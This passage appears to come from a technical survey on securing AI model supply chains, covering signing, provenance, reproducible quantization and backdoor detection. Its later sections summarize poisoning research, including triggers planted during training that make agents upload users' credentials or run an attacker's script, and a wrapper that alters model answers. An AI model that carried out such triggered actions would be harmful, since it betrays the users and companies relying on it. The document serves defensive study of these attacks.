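Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it when it reaches a hub, and again when someone selects it for an application or uses it to train another model. CoSAI also favors signing early, because an insider could alter the model between training and release. A second signature at publication is also worthwhile because it shows that the model went through the publisher's release process.

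On the user's side, the program that downloads the model has to check the signature. On KServe, that program is the storage initializer, which runs each time a new copy of the model server starts. The cluster can apply security rules before it starts anything, but at that point it has only the model's address, such as the name of a storage folder. Someone can change the files at that address between the approval and the download. Kliukovkin therefore puts the check in the storage initializer, the only part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte.

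A company can avoid some of this by packaging the model as a container image, the format clusters already use for software. The request to start the server can then include the image's digest, which the cluster can check before starting the server. The machine also keeps a copy of the image. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server with a 140-gigabyte model took 11.7 seconds to start on a machine that already had the image, and 40.7 minutes when it had to download the model again from ordinary storage. But the first download of the image took about twice as long as a plain download, and existing tools for checking container signatures need custom configuration to check model images.

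Kliukovkin measured what it costs to compute digests for ordinary downloads:

| Model size | Plain download | Digest computed during download | Digest computed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s (under 0.1% difference) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

The processor can compute a digest faster than the data arrives, so doing it during the download adds almost no time. A separate pass rereads the whole file. The 14-gigabyte file fit in the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the second read was quick, but the larger file had to be read from disk again. That took almost 20 minutes at about 118 megabytes a second, close to the limit of the disk in the test. A faster disk would probably reduce the 53% considerably.

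The experiment used a single machine with the storage right beside it. Kliukovkin, who also wrote the KServe proposal, did not measure how long the signature check itself takes. That time doesn't grow with the size of the model, though a Sigstore check may need to contact outside servers. The invoice company's compressed model might be a few gigabytes, so speed is no reason to skip verification.

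Kliukovkin argues that a missing signature, an unreachable server or a crashed verifier must all stop the model from starting, because an attacker who can replace a model in storage can also delete its signature. The proposal includes a warning-only mode for organizations still moving their existing models over, but Kliukovkin says it gives no integrity guarantee. Although strict checking lets an attacker with access to the storage keep the assistant offline, a company that pays invoices can probably tolerate a day's delay more easily than a tampered model.

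The proposal was still under review when Kliukovkin published the study, so KServe did not yet offer this check. Red Hat distributes a separate tool that verifies models after they reach the cluster's storage, but an administrator has to specify which ones.

### Between the check and the first answer

A file can change after it passes the signature check, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In Kliukovkin's design, the storage initializer verifies the model once and leaves it in a folder that other programs in the same group can reach. If one of them is malicious, it could alter the weights before the model server reads them. Giving the model server read-only access helps only a little, because the other programs may still be able to write to the folder. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, it loads the same folder again without a new check.

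CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check shortens the time between verification and use, but if it runs as a separate pass, the file has to be read twice. A loader could avoid most of this extra reading by computing the digests as it reads the weights into memory.

Some researchers want to check the model even closer to the point of use. Large models usually run on a GPU, a processor with its own memory, while ordinary verification runs on the computer's main processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns that an attacker could tamper with the data as it moves between the two. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes the digest once the weights are in the GPU's memory. It splits the weights into blocks, computes their digests simultaneously, then combines the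 results in pairs until one digest remains. GPUs are well suited to this work, and Gan and Ghodsi report that verifying a model was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on a main processor.

They report that the ordinary method took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards. This seems to differ from Kliukovkin's finding that digests add almost no time because the two studies concern different situations. A digest adds no delay when the download takes half an hour, but it can be the slowest step when a server repeatedly loads a model from fast local storage.

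GPU verification wouldn't help the invoice company much. An attacker who can change data on its way to the GPU probably has deep access to the server already, and could switch off the check or steal the payment credentials instead. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's verification software is secure. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two researchers at Intel, describes hardware attestation that is meant to remove that assumption, but its comparison lists tamper-proof verification as a capability of future Intel hardware. For now the company would gain more from read-only storage and from running fewer programs alongside the model.

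### Signing only the weights

Some organizations verify the weights but leave the surrounding text files unsigned. These can include the chat template, the configuration and the wrapper (a script that prepares the model's input and processes its output). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what an attacker can do with the unsigned files by modifying only a wrapper and its configuration, so that the wrapper inserted harmless text, such as a banner, into the model's answers. When the signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration, the inserted text reached the user in most trials on each of the five models in the main test. The signature remained valid because the wrapper changed the answer after the model had produced it.

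In the invoice assistant, a wrapper like this could replace the supplier's account number with another one if it processes the model's output before other software turns that output into a tool call. Tests of the model alone would not detect this.

Signing the whole bundle closes this gap, provided the company trusts the signer. The changed wrapper would no longer match its digest, so the check would fail. The researchers call the attack blocked "by construction", meaning they infer this from how signatures work and did not test it separately. An attacker posing as the official publisher could also sign the modified bundle, so the company must specify which signer it expects. The manifest also doesn't cover code that the wrapper downloads from another site when it starts.

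A GGUF file's digest covers the built-in chat template as well as the weights, so changing the template breaks the quantizer's signature. If the company uses its own reviewed template instead, as ThreatRoundup advises, the quantizer's signature doesn't cover the replacement. The company should then list the model file, the replacement template and any wrapper code in a new manifest and sign it.

Each edit to a file requires a new signature, because even an extra space changes the digest. This is annoying for text files that people adjust often. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* proposes a filter that ignores differences in spacing when it checks a wrapper, but acknowledges that a filter that ignores too much could let a meaningful change through. This is a real danger in Python, where indentation can change what a program does. Signing again after each edit is less convenient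 but easier to reason about.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. The catalog marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and users can verify them with the open-source signing tool and a certificate from NVIDIA's server. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy. NVIDIA adds it just before publication, so for signed models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, it can't show whether the weights were altered before NVIDIA received them.

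Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has experimented with signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the author uploads a model as usual and the hub signs it in the background under the author's account name. The hub then verifies the signature and displays the result. The case study says the format has been integrated into Kaggle, but it describes only an experiment in detail and does not give the number of signed models.

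Signing at upload makes signatures easy to produce but weaker as proof. Someone who steals an author's account can upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it. The hub also confirms the author's identity and does the signing, so an attacker who took over the hub might be able to sign in any author's name. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that attackers can get into a hub's internal systems. The transparency log would at least keep a public record of the false signatures. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is true only if the publisher signs independently of the distributor and the user checks the signature.

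There appears to be no current count of signed models across Hugging Face, but individual publishers do sign theirs. IBM announced that it had signed all the Granite 4.0 models it released there, though its instructions still describe signing as experimental and warn that later changes may break it. The instructions also refer to version 1.0.1 of the signing tool but give a command that installs version 1.1.1.

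Source code signing has been possible for much longer than model signing, so its adoption gives some idea of what to expect. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits (recorded changes to code) from popular projects between 2020 and 2024. A third of them had correct signatures, but GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Without those changes and the ones made by bots, the share was 9.65%. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59%. Almost all of these used PGP, an old system based on long-lived keys. Certificate-based signatures, including Sigstore's, made up 0.02% of the signed commits, though their share is growing.

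Code and models are different enough that neither percentage predicts how many models will have signatures. But the GitHub figures suggest that people sign far more often when the website does it for them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) summarizes usability research showing that developers adopt signing when it fits into their existing work and the tools are easy to use. This is a good argument for Kaggle's approach despite its weaknesses. A signature from the hub protects against tampering after upload, and most authors would probably never produce a stronger one themselves.

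Verification has received less attention. A user of NVIDIA's catalog has to install a tool, download a separate signature and certificate, and run a command. IBM's users also have to enter the right identity. Neither company's instructions include a figure for how many people do this. Kliukovkin describes verification on the serving side as still manual. Sigstore's developers designed their library so that frameworks such as PyTorch could build it in and sign a model whenever a developer saves one. Checking the signature whenever a developer loads a model would help the invoice company more, but somebody would have to maintain a list of trusted signers.

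## Recording and reproducing how a model was made

A valid signature doesn't show whether the person who quantized the invoice company's model started from the developer's real weights or a tampered copy. To find out, the company needs the file's provenance (a record of the inputs and steps that produced it) and some reason to believe that record.

### What a provenance record contains

Makers of ordinary software already have rules for such records. SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that covers them. The record usually takes the form of an attestation, a signed statement about a particular file. For the company's model, it could contain:

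- the builder, meaning the person or platform that ran the quantization
- the inputs, including the digest of the full-precision weights
- the steps, such as the version of the quantizing program and its settings
- the output, meaning the digest of the finished file

The digests connect one record to the next. If the developer publishes an attestation for the training run, its output digest should match the input digest in the quantizer's attestation. But the quantizer usually converts the developer's files to another format first, and that step needs its own record.

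SLSA's *Build* track has four levels, which differ mainly in how hard it is to forge the record.

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The build platform records the builder, the process and the main inputs, though the record may be incomplete and unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record, and users check that it is authentic | Tampering after the build |
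| 3 | The platform also stops separate runs from affecting each other and keeps its signing key away from the steps its users define | Tampering during the build |

Protecting the signing key matters because a build platform's users decide what runs on it. At level 2, a dishonest quantizer might add a step that finds the key and signs a false record. At level 3, the quantizer would have to break into the platform, which is beyond most attackers, according to SLSA.

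Provenance can catch an attack that signatures miss. If an attacker uses a publisher's stolen login to sign a malicious update built elsewhere, a company that requires provenance from the publisher's usual build platform would reject it. SLSA cites the attack on Codecov, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the folder that customers downloaded from. Provenance would have shown customers who checked it that the file had not come from the expected source.

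A SLSA level applies only to the file, not to its inputs. A quantized model could reach level 3 even if nobody knows where the original weights came from. SLSA also doesn't address producers who deliberately make something malicious. It partly helps with ordinary software, because the record leads back to source code that people can read. Reading a model's training code and data reveals much less, and even an accurate record can describe training on poisoned data.

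### Who backs the record

A record is weakest when its only support is the maker's own statement, signed or unsigned, such as a line in a model card naming the program that quantized the weights. If a hosted platform writes the record, the company can rely less on the maker's honesty but has to trust the platform's operator.

Trusted hardware reduces that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several research systems that apply this idea to models. One of them, AICert, produces a hardware proof that links a model to its training settings and the digests of its datasets. Liu and Tsai explain that such hardware could show that an approved quantizing program ran on the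 stated inputs, but not that the program works correctly. Somebody still has to review the program, and the hardware itself must be secure.

A record has the strongest support when an independent party follows it and gets exactly the same bytes. The company then doesn't need to trust the maker or the maker's hardware. Software projects call a build that can be repeated this way a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, now pass continuous tests of this kind.

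Hardly anyone could check a large model's training this way, because it would cost about as much as the original run and the data are often private. Most mainstream training platforms also favor ease of use over verifiability, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes a system for recording training runs. Quantization costs far less to repeat. Liu and Tsai did it on an Apple computer and a Linux workstation, so the company could reasonably hope for the strongest kind of evidence for this step.

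### What determines a quantized file

Liu and Tsai write the quantized file Q as the output of a transformation T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| Weights (W) | The full-precision file that goes into the quantizing program |
| Recipe (θ) | The format for each tensor, one of the tables of numbers that make up the model |
| Calibration data (C) | Statistics from running the model over sample text, which indicate which weights matter most |
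| Other components (M) | The tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| Environment (E) | The version of the quantizing program, how someone compiled it, and the type of processor |

The developer's signature covers at most the weights, W. Changing any other input can change Q, so an honest quantizer could produce many different files from the same signed W. The signature can't distinguish these from files a dishonest quantizer could produce.

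The environment is the surprising item on the list, because the same program can produce different files from the same inputs on different machines. When Liu and Tsai ran each of their test configurations ten times on a single machine, they got identical files. They then compared an Apple computer with a Linux PC, using the same weights and the same release of llama.cpp, the most common program for making GGUF files. Files in three of the four quantized formats they tried differed between the two machines.

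The cause was a compiler default. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, rounding the result once instead of twice. Compilers use this shortcut by default on one kind of machine and not on the other. The tiny difference in rounding can change which scale the search picks as best, and the program then stores different codes for that block of weights. An outside contributor to llama.cpp had already reported this problem and proposed turning the shortcut off. With it off, all four formats matched across the two machines.

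The change barely affects quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the shortcut off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai measured this on one small model in one format. The proposal dates from July 2026, and llama.cpp's maintainers had not adopted it by September.

### What the audit of 198 repositories found

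To find out how many popular files an outsider could check, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and removed two that held no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they looked for the source weights, the quantizing program and its version, the calibration data, and the build environment. Under this protocol, none of the 198 provided enough information to repeat the quantization exactly.

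This doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the files, or that nobody could reproduce them. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a repository could pass only if its publisher recorded those details elsewhere. Liu and Tsai therefore searched all 198 model cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting. For 148 of the repositories (74.7%), only the record of the build environment was missing. This is a lenient count because it includes repositories whose full-precision weights are public only in the model's declared parent, even if the publisher fine-tuned the model afterwards. If the repository itself must contain the full-precision weights, the number with both weights and calibration data falls to 111.

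The zero result mostly reflects what people record. In 44 cases the environment may not matter, since Liu and Tsai did not show that the formats involved vary between machines.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each, and compared the weights tensor by tensor. Using only the model card and the files the publisher had shared, they matched one of the eight. Most of the others failed because the publisher had used a custom recipe. For instance, the card gave the format as "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than that preset normally does. The full recipe is in the header of the finished file, so they could copy it from there.

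| Information supplied | x86 processor | arm64, default build | arm64, rounding shortcut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and published inputs | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the full recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Results were better on x86 processors, found in most PCs, because the quantizing code in recent releases doesn't use the shortcut on them by default. On arm64 processors, found in recent Apple computers, two 8-bit files still failed with the shortcut off because the program wrote blocks of zeros using different but equivalent codes. The remaining failure on both types of processor was a 4-bit file made with an older release. Compiling that release adapts the program to the exact processor of the machine used. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the one the publisher had used.

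Seven out of eight is encouraging, but we can't expect the same rate across the hub because all four repositories belong to one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Finding the success rate for the whole sample would require downloading and repeating everything that can be repeated, which nobody has done. Liu and Tsai can conclude only that someone willing to guess the environment can reproduce at least three of the 198 files.

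A match also doesn't cover the file's metadata, which the comparison left out partly because the quantizing program writes local file paths into it. The metadata includes the chat template, so a file could match on every weight and still carry a malicious template like the ones malspark found.

The calibration data was the hardest input to reconstruct. For one model, Liu and Tsai used a digest to confirm that they had the same sample text as the publisher, then recomputed the statistics with the stated release. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a file has to share the exact statistics and include their digest in the record.

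Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a manifest covering all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantization and post their results in a public transparency log, where ordinary users could look them up. Relying on rebuilders makes sense because a user who can repeat the quantization has no need to check someone else's copy. If the invoice company can do it, using its own copy instead of the stranger's is probably its safest option today, provided it can get the original weights with a signature it trusts.

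Even a perfect match shows only that the quantized model came from the recorded inputs. A publisher could choose harmful calibration data and record it honestly. Researchers have also prepared full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them, and repeating the quantization correctly reproduces the attack.

### Checking a random sample

A cheaper idea is to recompute part of the file. Suppose it has N blocks of weights and an attacker has altered m of them. A verifier picks a block at random, recomputes it from the original weights and compares. The chance of missing the alteration is 1 − m/N for one check, and (1 − m/N)^k for k checks, so the chance of catching it is about

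1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If the attacker has altered one block in a thousand, 3,000 random checks miss every altered block with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The checks therefore detect the tampering about 95% of the time, whether the model has a million blocks or a billion.

But the attacker chooses m. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights in the formats Liu and Tsai studied. The table gives the number of checks needed for 95% detection, assuming the verifier never checks the same block twice.

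| Altered blocks out of 27 million | Checks needed | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | About 3,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 | About 800,000 | 3% |
| 10 | About 7 million | 26% |
| 1 | About 25.7 million | 95% |

Even a few altered blocks can change what a model does. Liu and Tsai took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and made small changes to one row of its token table, which has a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The changes worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Changing one word is much less than planting a useful backdoor, but it shows that the number of altered blocks is a poor guide to the harm.

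Sampling also saves less than it appears to. To recompute a block, the verifier needs that block's original weights and proof that they are genuine. An ordinary digest covers the whole file, so the verifier has to download all of it, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

A targeted edit can also get through when the verifier checks every block. If the build environment is unknown, an honest copy may differ slightly from the verifier's, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering is fairly easy to detect within this setup, because changing a 4-bit code usually moves a weight about 20 times as far as a change of environment does. Even so, nearly 2 million such changes, just under 0.2% of the quantized weights they examined, could pass as normal variation in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The edits in the "hot" example were each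 small enough to stay within the tolerance, and none of the three statistical tests detected them.

If every untampered rebuild produces the same bytes, a verifier can require an exact match, and changing even one weight changes the digest. The compiler setting in llama.cpp therefore matters more for security than its effect on the model would suggest.

### Bills of materials and what governments ask for

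A bill of materials lists a system's components, while an attestation describes how a particular file was made. SLSA compares the list to the ingredients label on a food package, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and sealed lids that make the label believable. The list is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component. For example, if researchers announce a vulnerability in a version of PyTorch, the invoice company can search its list for that version.

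SPDX and CycloneDX are the dominant formats. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) found that the standards for ordinary software did not capture everything in an AI system, and both formats have been gaining fields for models and datasets.

In May 2026, the national cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published the minimum elements they agreed an AI list should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The seven groups of elements cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the list should give its name, version, producer, license and digest, how the producer trained it and which model it descends from. For each dataset, it should give the digest, the origin and how people collected and processed the data.

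This would be a great improvement on most model cards. But no element specifically covers the quantization recipe or how the quantizing program was compiled. Calibration text might fit under datasets, though the guidance doesn't mention it. Someone quantizing a model could therefore fill in every element and still leave others unable to repeat the work. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also acknowledges that a list alone is not enough and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

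In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which applies to all software. It adds component digests and the list author's signature to the 2021 elements, but nothing specific to AI. The list's author must also state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. This would suit the company's quantized model, whose compiler should be listed as "unknown". The document includes no test of whether a list is accurate or complete, though it suggests tools that can look for missing components.

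Neither document is binding, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Morgan Lewis' law firm briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Act contains obligations that parallel the G7 guidance and will be binding once they take effect.

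Erfan and colleagues examined how much of this information is available for public models on Hugging Face. They collected the records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used a tool from OWASP, a software security organization, to generate a bill of materials for each model from the contents of its repository. Every bill of materials had the required basic fields, but information about limitations, safety risks, intended use and environmental impact was often thin or absent, and many models had no meaningful description.

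The complete basic fields show little, because they cover only the minimal structure the format needs to identify a model. Erfan and colleagues made the lists themselves, so the study does not show how many publishers provide one. It also measures whether a field has content, not whether the content is true. The missing fields are stronger evidence, because a tool can't recover what the publisher never wrote down, although some fields may be missing because the tool overlooked details in the text of a model card.

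*AIBoMGen* attributes the slow adoption of these lists to limited awareness, immature tools and the effort of updating the lists by hand. Its system creates a signed list during training that records the datasets, the environment and the digests. An equivalent for quantized models would be quite easy to build, because the quantizing program already has access to its version, its recipe and the calibration file it read.

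## Testing the weights, and testing which model a service runs

A correctly signed model with an accurate provenance record can still contain a backdoor, so the invoice company also needs ways to check the model itself for one.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. That requirement would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than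 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran each setup three times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. It was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

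Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly's team trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions, but it is very different from sending a payment to the wrong account. The pretraining experiments did not include the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors, and argues that getting pages into a training set is harder for attackers than writing enough of them.

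The closest thing to a replication is *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned agents to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. As before, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage, but the number needed was higher than 250. The attacker also needed enough clean data, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models uploaded credentials without the trigger too, which makes them easy to catch.

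In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action during pretraining, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. Any file path containing the word "anthropic" was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a fake note about a software change. Fake conversations that demonstrated the behavior reached only 3.2%, so a filter for planted chat transcripts would miss the more dangerous documents.

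That 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent ran the script on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of training text fixed, so their experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the text grows. But it suggests that teaching a model a harmful action that survives later training takes far more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish.

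The company can't assume that later clean training removes a backdoor, although it sometimes does. In Hu and colleagues' models, training on human preferences left the attack almost unchanged. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

Training data with fewer than 250 poisoned examples can still be unsafe. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number of poisoned examples fixed and got success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples the attacker chose. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that failed on their own could plant a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. A filter that scores each example separately could underestimate the risk from such a set.

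### Searching for the trigger

Ordinary performance tests don't help much, because a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original model on 18 standard benchmarks.

A scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tries to recover the trigger instead. It takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoning data:

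1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which often makes the model repeat fragments of its training data.
2. It picks out short strings from those fragments as possible triggers.
3. It puts each string into prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output much more predictable.
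4. It ranks the candidates. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

The tester needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Microsoft tried on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. That sample of clean models is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. That error rate would make it useless on a hub with millions of models.

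The 36 of 41 result also covers only backdoors with fixed outputs. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A trigger that isn't a fixed phrase also may not appear in the memorized text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. This tested the scanner's reliance on memorization, not the complete scanner.

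*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the fine-tuned model's weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Both models in the test were small, and the method can raise false alarms when training recipes differ. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train a model to evade it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in some part of the weights.

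A tester can look for the harmful action instead of the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their poisoned models ordinary prompts without the trigger and raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 2.0, the models uploaded credentials on 2% to 4% of these prompts. A model fine-tuned only on the clean examples never did so in 12,000 trials. At the lowest rate they measured, 2.06%, about 145 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. But they knew which command to look for. The invoice company could look for payments to accounts not on file, though at such a high temperature even a clean model might garble an account number.

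Backdoor triggers are harder to find without the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried two methods on six fine-tuned models. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt surfaced triggers in 2.16% of iterations, and repeating the same prompt surfaced them in 0.83%.

### Probing the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a trigger from these activations. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), probes on three models were over 96% accurate at distinguishing contexts with a trigger from those without. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a trigger that made the model switch from English to French or German. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the paper found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary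 ones almost perfectly.

The researchers in both studies already had triggered prompts to learn from. The invoice company doesn't, and if it did, it would already know about the backdoor. The researchers also measured accuracy on test sets in which half the contexts contained a trigger. If a probe with 96% accuracy wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary text, it would raise 400 false alarms in 10,000 harmless emails. Some of the accuracy in *Lazare, veni foras* may not come from the trigger, because classifiers could predict the label better than chance from the text before the trigger appeared.

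*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports a better result, an AUROC above 99%, for probes on models with deliberately planted backdoors. If one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt are picked at random, the probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could raise an alarm while the assistant is running, but using it to test a model before deployment would still require a prompt that activates the backdoor.

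Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* found that switching off many of the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from changing language.

### Comparing a model with its claimed base

A fine-tuned model differs from its base whether or not anyone poisoned it, so a tester needs to know how much change is normal. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the change in each tensor with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

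D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of the suspect model's weights that are no larger than x, and G(x) is the same share for the base model. The researchers took the largest D across all tensors and compared it with the largest D for a model fine-tuned by the same recipe on clean data only. The poisoned model's value was 2.2 times the clean model's at 4 billion parameters (0.0067 against 0.0030) and about 1.5 times at 8 billion.

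To use this method, the company would need the base model, the publisher's training recipe and enough computing power to repeat the fine-tuning on clean data. The publisher could misstate the recipe. The study gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and two model sizes are too few to set a reliable cutoff.

| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
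| Recovering memorized triggers | Weights | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Ranking tokens from the weights | Fine-tuned weights | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Possible when training recipes differ |
| Sampling at high temperature | Weights and a way to recognize the harmful action | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | Harmful action on 2% to 4% of prompts | 0 in 12,000 trials |
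| Probing activations | Weights and labeled examples with the trigger | Three models | Over 96% accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Comparing weights with the base | Base model and a clean model made by the same recipe | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | Poisoned model moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far | No rate available |

Some scanners do worse than the table might suggest. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rated clean models "suspicious" during development, and cautions that testing it on a small set of models doesn't measure its accuracy on new ones.

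### Testing where a model came from

A lineage test asks whether two models share an origin. Developers start training from random weights, and even long fine-tuning leaves traces of that starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) begins with the hypothesis that two models had separate random starts. The test generates altered copies that would be equally likely if the hypothesis were true, for example by shuffling the order of neurons in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. It then compares the similarity of the real pair with the similarity of the copies:

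p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the real pair) / (1 + number of copies)

If the real pair is more similar than all 999 copies, p is 0.001, which is strong evidence of a shared origin. This exact calculation depends on assumptions about the models' architecture and training, but not about their training data. A second version of the test drops those assumptions but gives only approximate p-values. It can match individual parts of two models, and it identified which parts of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

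The company could use a lineage test to catch an uploader who puts a famous name on an unrelated model. The test wouldn't catch a poisoned fine-tune, which should pass because it descends from the famous model. Finding a shared origin also doesn't establish which model came first, since both could descend from a third.

### Testing a model behind a service

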